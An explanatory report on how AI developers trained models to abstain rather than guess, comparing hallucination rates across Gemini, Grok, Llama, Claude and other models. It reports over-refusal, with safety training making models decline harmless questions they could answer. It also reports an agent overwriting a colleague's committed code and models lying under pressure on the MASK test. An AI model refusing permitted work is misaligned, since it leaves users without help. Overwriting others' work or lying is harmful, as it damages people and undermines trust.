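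Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 looks like the best way to isolate a change in post-training, because the two models came out less than three months apart and had the same stated goals. But the pretraining may also have changed, or Anthropic may have added data later. Mythos 5.1 has knowledge up to June 2026, the month Anthropic released Mythos 5, so it must have learned from newer material. Anthropic may have lowered the reward for abstaining, given more weight to helpfulness, or trained the model on more tasks where only a right answer counts. Or it may not have changed any of these deliberately, and the model may have become more willing to answer as a side effect of training for coding and research.

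## What have Google, xAI, Meta and other developers published?

The hallucination rate of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% to 4% in under a year, and the company has explained little of the change. Meta, by contrast, described step by step in 2024 how it taught Llama 3 to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the resulting models were only moderately cautious. Other developers often describe their training at length but barely mention abstention.

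### How Gemini stopped guessing

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 | Neither per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, v1 | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025, v1 | 54% | 91% | about 12 | 42 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026, v1 | 55% | about 49% | 33 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026, v1 | 50% | 15% | 42 | 8 | 42 |
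| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026, v1.1 | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, v1.1 | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5 | 37 |

Argon's results on the old questions come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the version 1.1 results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The 91% for Gemini 3 Flash comes from TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, and Artificial Analysis lists the accuracy of Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for 3.1 Pro is calculated from its net score of 33 on the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues. With 55 right answers per 100 questions, that score means it gave 22 wrong answers to the 45 questions it didn't get right.

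The most informative comparison is between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists their model cards' publication dates as 18 November 2025 and 19 February 2026. Both models have knowledge up to January 2025 and answer about 55% of the questions correctly, but the newer one gives about half as many wrong answers. Greater knowledge can't explain that, and newer training data probably can't either, which makes this a cleaner comparison than Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1. The most likely cause is post-training.

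Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious but still gave almost as many right answers. Either nearly all the guesses it dropped would have been wrong, or it had learned enough to make up for the correct guesses it lost.

Google didn't disclose its training methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro in any detail. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* mentions only reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. In the experiments on open models, this kind of training made models abstain less when it rewarded only correct answers. Something else must have pushed Gemini strongly toward abstaining. Google may have rewarded abstention directly, or the model may have become better at following the test's instruction to admit ignorance.

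On the version 1 questions, wrong answers fell by another 14 per 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, and right answers fell by 5. If the two models know about the same amount, roughly a quarter of the answers Argon held back would have been right. A higher confidence threshold would produce this pattern, but Argon is a new generation of model, so the change is harder to attribute to post-training alone.

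Google also had a reason to care about this test. AA-Omniscience began to count towards the Intelligence Index a month before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, and Google cares enough about the index that Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists it first among the benchmark results.

When Argon launched, Artificial Analysis's index gave 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the hallucination rate, according to its version history. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. Astra was 13 percentage points more accurate, which gave it a 1.3-point advantage on the index, but its hallucination rate was 51% against Argon's 15%, which gave Argon a 1.8-point advantage. If Argon had guessed as freely as Astra, it would have scored about 51 and ranked below GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper OpenAI model. The credit for abstaining was therefore large enough to change Argon's rank,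 though this doesn't prove that Google trained for the index.

### Did Argon change in October, or did the test?

Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on 30 September and 4% four weeks later. Argon ran at "high", its highest reasoning setting, both times. The grader was also the same, since Artificial Analysis had last replaced it in August.

Two other things did change. Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and could have adjusted the model before then. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to the version 1.1 questions, after correcting ambiguous and faulty ones.

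The new questions are the more likely explanation, even though models scored 2 points lower on them on average while Argon scored 4 points higher. Correcting faulty questions lowers the hallucination rate far more for a model that gives few wrong answers than for one that gives many. Suppose 5 of every 100 old questions had a wrong reference answer, and the models answered all 5 correctly but were marked wrong. Argon had about 7.5 answers per 100 marked wrong, so 5 of those would have been correct. Fixing the questions would leave 2.5 errors among the 45 questions it didn't get right, lowering its rate from 15% to about 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 had 24 answers per 100 marked wrong, so the same correction would lower its rate only from 73% to 68%. The actual rates on version 1.1 are 4% for Argon and 69% for Fable.

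The 5 is an invented number, and the fit is not perfect. The same calculation would take GPT-6 Astra from 51% to 44%, but its rate on the new questions is 50%. Artificial Analysis also removed easy questions and added new ones, which could change every model's rate in ways this calculation ignores. Running the current Argon on the old questions would show whether the model itself changed. Without that test, an unannounced change remains possible, and the drop from 49% to 15% is a safer measure of how much Google changed its models' behaviour than the drop to 4%.

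### What Google has said about training for factuality

Google was more open about this in 2023. Its technical report on the first Gemini models listed three behaviours it trained for. The model should stick to the source if a prompt supplied one, and should not make things up if a factual question came without one. It should also admit that it couldn't respond if a question had no answer, for instance because its premise was false. Google called this last behaviour "hedging", though it is abstention as this report uses the term.

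Google taught these behaviours by fine-tuning on sets of examples it had built, then using reinforcement learning from human feedback. It compared the finished Gemini Pro with a version that hadn't received the factuality training. The finished version correctly abstained on 69% of unanswerable prompts, while the other version never did. The share of inaccurate responses to factual prompts fell from 6.7% to 3.8% with the training.

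This is rare evidence from inside a major lab that post-training can teach a model to abstain when it almost never did before. But it concerns questions with no answer, which are probably easier to recognise than questions about obscure facts. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, so either the improvement hadn't extended to obscure facts or it hadn't lasted.

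By 2025, Google's discussion of factuality had shifted to search. The Gemini 2.5 technical report described training models to write queries for Google Search and combine the results into sourced answers. This focus might explain why Gemini models of that period guessed so often when they had to answer from memory.

Google researchers have also studied a goal other than abstention, in which a model still answers but words the answer to match its confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed a way to measure this. A grader rates how decisively a response states each claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate the model's confidence in the claim by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many agree with it. Then

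faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model names Toots Thielemans as the harmonica player on *The Rockford Files* without hedging, but only 3 of 10 further samples agree. Its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.3, so its faithfulness is 0.3. Hedging enough to lower its decisiveness to 0.3 would have made the answer perfectly faithful, though the name would still have been wrong. When the researchers tested Gemini and GPT models, most answers were decisive even when the models' confidence was low. Asking the models to express uncertainty produced hedges, but these matched the models' confidence only loosely.

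AA-Omniscience gives no credit for hedging, so a model trained only for faithfulness would keep a high hallucination rate on that test. This research therefore can't by itself explain the Gemini 4 models' results.

### What Google leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish at least some of their own hallucination results. Google has published less. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that this seemed to break a promise to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, which the company had repeated at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A spokesperson replied that a card was coming.

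Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November, announced that it included more information than before about training data, distribution and intended uses. Its one sentence on hallucination listed it as a general limitation of such models. Mashable's *Google won’t say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026) reported that the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, didn't mention hallucination. The omission mattered more than usual because Google was making the model the default in its products. Klaudia Jaźwińska, a researcher at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, told Mashable that people choose to use a chatbot, whereas many see AI answers in Google Search without asking for them.

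Google didn't give Mashable a hallucination rate. Its spokesperson promised more information on safety evaluations in June and said that hallucination rates had "steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance". The AA-Omniscience results fit this claim poorly. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 15 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was then about 39 points lower, although its accuracy was nearly the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Google didn't say how it measured hallucination. It may have counted errors as a share of all claims, a figure that would fall as models became more knowledgeable.

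The spokesperson also cited FunSearch as an automated quality check. This Google DeepMind system searches for programs that solve mathematical problems and automatically scores each program. It is an odd example because most factual questions have no such automatic scorer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, guessed that Google had kept quiet because its results weren't impressive. That may be true of the Flash models, given Gemini 3 Flash's 91%, but it is less convincing for the company as a whole, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best net score on AA-Omniscience that April.

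Mashable also cited abstention rates from the FACTS benchmark. Even with a search tool, Gemini 3 Pro abstained less often than GPT-5, two Claude models and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its low abstention rate was not limited to closed-book questions. Mashable misread Gemini 3 Pro's overall and search scores on FACTS when it suggested that Google's AI answers might be right only 68.8% to 83.8% of the time. FACTS uses difficult questions, so these scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary searches.

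Later cards changed little. The August 2026 card for Gemini 3.7 Flash lists hallucination as a general limitation and gives no rate. It reports that "unjustified refusals" rose by 0.84 percentage points from the previous version, but this figure measures how often the model refused borderline requests it should have answered. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash card repeats the sentence on hallucination and refers readers to the 3.7 card for more about limitations. The 3.7 card in turn refers them to the 3.6 card.

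For Argon, Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long. Its section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, which leaves little room to describe reward settings or the training questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best net score so far, had no entry in Google DeepMind's list of model cards in November. Only selected users had access to it at its launch in late October.

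### Grok's change of habit

xAI's models changed nearly as sharply. When AA-Omniscience launched, Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and ranked near the top mainly because of its accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2025) observed. By April 2026 one version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 22% and another had 17%. Both carry the label 0309 on the leaderboard, and the more cautious one adds "v2". If xAI revised a single model, as the names suggest, the five-point difference probably came from further post-training or from different settings.

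Grok 4.20's caution seems to have reduced its right answers more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. It gave at least 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, but also at least 7 fewer right ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost no right answers. Grok 4.20 may know less than Grok 4, or it may decline questions it could have answered.

xAI came closest to an explanation in November 2025, before Grok 4.20, when it announced Grok 4.1. The company said it had focused part of post-training on reducing factual errors in answers to people looking for information. On a sample of real user questions, with search available, the hallucination rate fell from about 12% for Grok 4 Fast to about 4% for Grok 4.1. On a test of 500 biographies, it fell from about 10% to 3%. The announcement doesn't describe the rewards or the training examples, and models that search can make fewer errors without abstaining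 more.

xAI's model cards from that period are about other things. They cover dangerous knowledge, political bias, flattery and deception. For deception they use MASK, the test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 did so 43% of the time, and Grok 4.1 slightly more often, even as xAI was advertising fewer hallucinations. The two results are compatible, because MASK measures lying and not recall.

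Later Grok models haven't kept the lead. Grok 4.7 was available by late October 2026, but no Grok model was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

### How Meta taught Llama 3 to decline

Meta described its method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on its open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, rather than add new facts.

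This principle drew on research by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, some of them at Google, who fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it gave wrong answers about things it had known before. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts apparently teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

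Meta's procedure had six steps, and Llama 3 itself did most of the work:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question that the passage answers.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without seeing the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 check each answer against the passage.
5. Have Llama 3 rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a response that declines the question, and use it as a training example.

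The fifth step separates confabulations from vague answers and refusals. A vague answer isn't right, but it doesn't mislead people the way a specific false date does. Meta also collected a small set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where the pretraining data is often contradictory or wrong, because checking answers against a false passage would teach the model the wrong behaviour.

Later research mostly supports this method. Yue and Vance found that a judge without reference answers accepted false ones, and this method avoided that problem by letting the judge read the passage. The questions came from the pretraining data, so the model had seen every fact at least once and learned to decline questions about facts it had not retained. Such questions are probably closer to the difficult cases on AA-Omniscience than questions about invented people are.

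However, Meta didn't publish how many answers it sampled per question or how it defined "consistently". If it required every sample to be wrong, the number of samples would work like a confidence threshold, because a model with probability q of being right gets all n samples wrong with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of being right | All wrong in 5 samples | All wrong in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
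| 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

With 5 samples, the model would learn to decline a third of the questions it has a 20% chance of getting right. With 20 samples, it would decline almost none of those, and only about a third of the questions it gets right 5% of the time. Either way, the method mostly teaches a model to decline questions it almost always gets wrong, and does little about those it gets wrong two times out of three. KARL, the reinforcement learning method from Gao and colleagues, has much the same effect because it rewards abstaining only when every sampled answer is wrong.

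The results are what one would expect from such a low threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was moderately cautious, with a hallucination rate of 51% when AA-Omniscience launched. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was much less cautious in the tests by Wei and colleagues, which used different questions. Before their extra training, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 78% of the questions it didn't get right. Training with the ternary reward then removed more than half of its wrong answers, so the original recipe evidently left a lot of room for improvement, at least in the small model.

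Meta has been less open about its later products. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that training went from light fine-tuning to reinforcement learning to light preference training. It also advertised fewer refusals on contested political and social topics, but those are policy refusals. Meta's researchers have continued to publish on abstention, and AbstentionBench and TruthRL came largely from the company, but neither paper describes how Meta trains the assistants it releases.

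### What other developers reward

In its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI describes a reward that discourages expressions of doubt. During one stage of reinforcement learning, the model compares its own responses using written criteria, some of which forbid disclaimers and hedges, such as a warning that the answer might be inaccurate. Moonshot acknowledged that the criteria could favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

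Researchers found the same bias in reward models trained on human choices, but here the developer wrote it down as a rule. Kimi K2 also guessed more on AA-Omniscience than Llama 3.1 405B, as you would expect from the rule. The match is only suggestive, because the rule concerns the wording of answers and the two models differ in many other ways.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to avoid one kind of confabulation, which is making factual claims that the material it has been given doesn't support. It built a judge to find sentences containing such claims, modelled on the part of FACTS that supplies documents. Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen3 in 2025, adding rewards for accurate answers based on retrieved documents. Rewards like these teach a model to stay close to a text, but not necessarily what to do without one, which is all that closed-book tests measure.

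Alibaba also tracked a behaviour closer to abstention, using an internal test of questions with false premises, on which a model should point out the problem instead of inventing an answer. Qwen3's score improved during the last two stages of post-training, which came after the stage that rewarded correct solutions to reasoning problems. This suggests that general training can repair some of the damage that reasoning training does, but false premises are only one reason to abstain.

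DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes abstention that the developer didn't intend. R1 was less accurate than the older DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA because, according to DeepSeek, safety training had made it decline some of the questions. DeepSeek said R1's accuracy would have been above 70% without this training, so the model knew many of the answers it withheld. On a leaderboard, these refusals would look like caution about facts.

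Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, also from 2025, describes a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at rare faults such as mixing languages, repeating text and making formatting mistakes. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron Nano 9B V2 describes training for instruction following, tool use and general helpfulness. Neither description includes a reward for abstaining, but Nemotron had a better net score at launch than other models of its size. A developer can apparently get a fairly cautious model without making abstention a named goal, perhaps through the fine-tuning examples it happens to use.

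Xiaomi is one of the most cautious open-weight developers, and its models' caution is among the hardest to explain. Its MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a hallucination rate of 25% in April 2026. Xiaomi's report on an earlier model, MiMo-V2-Flash, describes training several specialist models and then teaching a single student model to imitate their choices word by word. A student trained this way would learn its teachers' willingness to abstain along with their skills. If Xiaomi used the same method for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one cautious teacher for factual questions might have been enough to make the model cautious.

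Cohere's Command A+ had a rate of 14% on version 1.1, the lowest of any model outside Google. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and it trained the earlier Command A largely to answer from a customer's documents and cite them. If Command A+ was trained similarly, it might decline to answer when it has no document to use, which would partly explain its low rate. This is a guess based on its predecessor.

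## What is lost when a model abstains more often?

Of every 100 of the latest AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 2 wrong and gave no full answer to about 50. Some of the answers it withheld would probably have been right. How many right answers a model gives up for each wrong one it avoids depends on its confidence threshold, how much it knows and how well it judges its own answers.

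### Errors against questions answered

The table again uses the imaginary, perfectly calibrated model whose confidence in its answers to 100 questions ranges from 10% to 95%. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers given | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
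| 0% | 100 | 55 | 45 | 45% | – |
| 25% | 80 | 53 | 27 | 34% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 47 | 13 | 22% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 40 | 35 | 5 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 4 |

Plotted with questions answered on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis, these rows form a rising curve. The first abstentions lose few right answers because the answers they remove are nearly always wrong, but the last ones lose many. Withholding an answer that has probability *q* of being right loses, on average, q/(1 − q) right answers for each wrong one avoided. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, this ratio reaches *k* when q = k/(1 + k), and withholding answers more likely to be right than that does more harm than good.

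Real models also lose more right answers for each wrong one avoided as the penalty for errors rises. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with no penalty, it got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, losing about 0.2 right answers for each wrong one avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75% but right answers to about 63%, a loss of about 7 right answers for each additional wrong one avoided.

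Changing a model's threshold moves it along its curve, but more knowledge or better self-assessment moves the curve itself. More knowledge lowers the error rate even when the model answers everything. Better self-assessment lowers it only when the model withholds some answers, because more of the withheld answers are wrong. A model with no self-assessment would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its curve would be flat.

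### Why did the new version abstain more?

A second round of questions can separate these causes. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let a model decline questions, then asked those questions again with a prompt that required an answer. Adding the second round's results shows how many questions the model can answer correctly and how many of those it had declined.

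Suppose an old version gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all. With a prompt that encourages caution, it declines 30 and gives 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Three possible successors also decline 30:

| New version | Right | Wrong | Right when it must answer all 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 60 | Only the threshold |
| B | 55 | 15 | 60 | Self-assessment |
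| C | 56 | 14 | 70 | Knowledge |

Accuracy and abstention rates from a single run can't distinguish B from C with any confidence.

Pan and colleagues measure self-assessment with their Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 0 if the model declines at random and 1 if it always declines the harder questions first. The researchers can't observe these chances directly in the two rounds, so they assume that both follow from hidden scores with a joint normal distribution. They find the correlation ρ that best fits the counts and convert it to the index with (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

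The study tested five open models with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The standard deviation of the abstention rate across prompts averaged 39% of its mean, compared with only 9% for the index, which measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline. The prompts therefore mostly changed how often the models abstained. Among the 16 models in the full study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index on SimpleQA, at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These Claude models were more inclined to decline questions than the others, and also better at choosing which ones to decline.

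Developers rarely publish results from the second round. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model got 46.9% of AA-Omniscience questions right, got 26.5% wrong and declined 26.6%. The published scores for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, imply about 49% right, 35% wrong and 16% declined. Per 100 questions, Sonnet 5 gave about 2 fewer right answers and more than 8 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade for nearly any use, but either a higher threshold for answering or better self-assessment could have produced it. Anthropic also warns that monitoring flagged the second half of the training run as unhealthy, which may have affected the results.

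Claude Mythos 5 got 20.9% of the same questions wrong and declined 5.7%. It made fewer errors than Sonnet 5 and gave far more right answers. Sonnet 5 could not achieve both improvements by changing its threshold for abstaining.

### What a wrong answer costs

Models X and Y from the earlier comparison of measures tie when *k* is about 0.19. The table shows how quickly their scores diverge as errors become more harmful.

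| Harm of a wrong answer (k) | 60 right, 36 wrong | 55 right, 9 wrong | No answers at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 46 | 0 |
| 5 | −120 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | −300 | −35 | 0 |

These scores include no penalty for abstaining, although the user still has to find the answer elsewhere. If each abstention loses a quarter of the points that a right answer earns, the break-even value of *k* rises from 0.19 to 0.48, because the cautious model abstains on 36 questions and the other on only 4.

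In brainstorming, *k* is close to zero for ideas because people discard the bad ones. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing company Jasper, told Fortune (2023) that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers angles they wouldn't have thought of. But a made-up statistic in a marketing pitch can do damage, so even in brainstorming a model should be freer with suggestions than with facts.

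For medical questions, the last row of the table may be the most realistic. In that row, the cautious model is far better than the other one, but people would be better off using neither unless someone checks the answers. The Qwen3-4B model that Jha and colleagues trained with their highest reward for abstaining is a real example. On medical exam questions, it scores better than the untrained version when *k* is above about 1, but its score falls below zero when *k* is above about 4.7, so it isn't safe enough to use alone at those values.

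Errors in medicine also come from tools that aren't used for medical advice. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study that found OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper invented text in transcripts of medical conversations.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can act on a wrong belief before anyone sees it. If a task depends on ten facts and the agent is right about each 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. In one incident Anthropic describes, Sonnet 5 overwrote a colleague's committed code fix after reasoning that the commits weren't "real". But an overnight job that halts at the first doubt may achieve nothing. The confidence an agent needs before acting should therefore depend on the action, ranging from low for a step it can undo to very high for deleting someone's work.

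### How many declined questions could the model have answered?

The share of declined questions that a model would have answered correctly ranges from about a tenth to well over half, depending on the model and the question. In the SimpleQA experiment that told models to guess, it was about 9% for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the tests by Pan and colleagues, and working backwards from its Refusal Index gives a share of roughly a fifth.

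These abstentions were mostly sensible. Answering a group of questions with a 27% success rate is worthwhile only if *k* is below about 0.37. Each group includes questions the model could have answered, but it would have given about three wrong answers for each right one, or many more in GPT-5 mini's case.

A model that abstains more often can lose answers it would have gotten right. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models logic problems that all had a definite answer, first with the options "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" added. With the extra option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the problems the models had answered "Unknown", the models got about 66%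 right.

Guessing alone would get 50% right, so the share the models got right overstates what they knew. If they solved some problems and guessed the rest, they solved about a third. "Unknown" also may not have been an abstention. In these datasets it is a legitimate answer for problems whose premises don't settle the matter, and the models nearly always explained their choice by calling the problem unanswerable. Some of the errors were probably bad logic rather than excess caution. But replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, which is hard to explain as bad logic. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

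The Arctic science test shows how a scoring method can hide over-abstention. ChatGPT Astra had the highest overall score in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, at 54.1%, even though it declined 63% of the questions that had a correct option. Half of the test's questions had no correct option, so abstaining was correct for those, and a model that declined everything would have scored 50%. Both halves offered the option to abstain, so the results can't show how many of the declined questions Astra knew the answer to.

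### How much accuracy does abstention training cost?

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to decline questions they couldn't answer, then tested them on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The last row of the table covers the medical experiment by Jha and colleagues.

| Model and test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
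|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 63% → 52% | 20% → 9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 45% → 44% | 30% → 11% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trivia | 68% → 53% | 20% → 9% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 65% → 48% | 27% → 10% | 1.0 |

With the same training method, Gemma lost about twenty times as many right answers per avoided error as Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen also started with more wrong answers, so it had more chances to abstain without losing a right one. The medical result is less wasteful than it looks, because the reward that Jha and colleagues used implies that a model should abstain when it is less than 65% likely to be right. At that threshold, it should give up as many as 1.9 right answers to avoid one wrong one.

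Accuracy can also fall on unrelated tasks. After the same training, Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 66% to 42% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 63% to 37%, while Gemma's barely changed. The scores don't show how much of the drop came from new abstentions and how much from new mistakes. A developer who tested these models only on trivia would have missed the drop.

### Does safety training make models decline harmless facts?

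Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines safe requests, not how often it abstains because it doesn't know the answer. XSTest, as *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes it, includes 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and a model should answer all of them. OR-Bench is a larger test of the same kind. A model could answer every prompt in both and still say "I don't know" to half of all trivia questions.

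Published refusal rates don't always reflect how a developer trained the model. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself refused 6.2%. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. That test had only 12 benign prompts, each repeated five times, and its results are weak evidence of how either model handles questions outside biology, such as one about coal coke.

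Son and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the original versions of the same three models only on safety examples, using a dataset meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones that look similar.

| Model | Declined trivia questions | Right on trivia | Wrong on trivia | Refused safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17% → 32% | 63% → 49% | 20% → 19% | 26% → 12% |
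| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% → 40% | 45% → 39% | 30% → 21% | 35% → 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12% → 42% | 68% → 45% | 20% → 13% | 83% → 80% |

All three models declined far more trivia questions after the training, even though it was about safety. Almost all of Llama's extra abstentions replaced correct answers. But all three models improved on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, so a lab that relied on such a test would have concluded that the training had made its model more willing to answer.

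The effect also occurred in reverse in two of the three models. When the models were trained to decline questions they couldn't answer, Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose from 26% to 60% and Qwen's rose from 35% to 55%, but Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%.

Part of the reason may be that abstentions and policy refusals overlap inside the model. For each kind, Son and colleagues measured how the model's internal activity differed between a question it refused and a nearly identical one it answered. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to detect policy refusals also detected abstentions with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on abstentions detected policy refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

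These models were small, and their narrow fine-tuning also made some of them worse in general. Gemma's score on a broad set of exam questions fell from 71% to 57% after the safety training, so some of its new abstentions may reflect lost ability rather than a spillover of caution. The order of training also mattered a great deal. When the researchers taught abstention first and safety second, Gemma got 67% of the trivia questions right and only 9% wrong, which was almost the original model's accuracy with less than half the errors. The opposite order cut its accuracy to 44%. Spillover is a real risk, but a lab can avoid much of it.

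On sensitive subjects, safety training can make a model withhold things it knows. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models how people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa answer survey questions. As the open model OLMo-32B went through three stages of post-training, its refusal rate on topics such as religious tolerance and gay rights rose from 9% to 19% to 36%. The accuracy of the answers it gave hardly changed between the last two stages. Across the instruction-tuned models, the refusal rate was 24% on sensitive questions and 12% on benign ones. Some prompts asked for the model's own view, though, and a model that declines to give its view isn't withholding knowledge.

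Rewording safety examples is one way to limit unnecessary refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe when their training examples explained what was wrong with a harmful request but left out the statement of refusal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that trying to remove excess caution after training by suppressing abstention inside a model may also weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

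A large lab can apparently raise abstention without raising over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 5 declined about 10 percentage points more factual questions than Sonnet 4.6, while its over-refusal score in Anthropic's automated audit was about the same. The exception was a set of cybersecurity coding tasks, where it refused more legitimate requests. It also did slightly worse on Anthropic's "wet blanket" measure, which covers replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic suggests a link to the model's reduced flattery, which seems more plausible than a link to abstention, because a model that has learned not to praise bad ideas could easily become too negative about good ones.

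### Would users leave?

Wei Xing argues that people want confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. On Chatbot Arena, replies that cited a lack of ability or information usually lost the vote, which fits the first claim. But a vote against one reply is weak evidence that someone would stop using the product, especially if the alternative is a chatbot that misleads them. Businesses also have a reason to prefer caution, because they face the consequences when their chatbots mislead customers.

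The argument also depends on how often a model would abstain in ordinary use. On ChatGPT-like prompts, OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses. If the model were well calibrated and declined whenever it was less than 50% sure, at least half of the withheld responses would have been wrong, so it would decline at most about 12% of prompts. At a 75% threshold, the limit would be about 23%. The real figures would probably be much lower, since a model can leave one doubtful claim out of a long response. Xing's worry is reasonable for very high thresholds and much less so for moderate ones.

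**Hedged answers** give users information that an abstention withholds. In the capital cities game, people looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the AI agent expressed doubt. If users catch 90% of the wrong answers that come with a hedge, an error with a *k* of 3 does about a tenth of its usual harm, and the confidence a model needs to justify answering falls from 75% to 23%. This estimate ignores the time people spend checking, and it holds only if models hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong. Google's researchers found that hedges matched the models' confidence only loosely.

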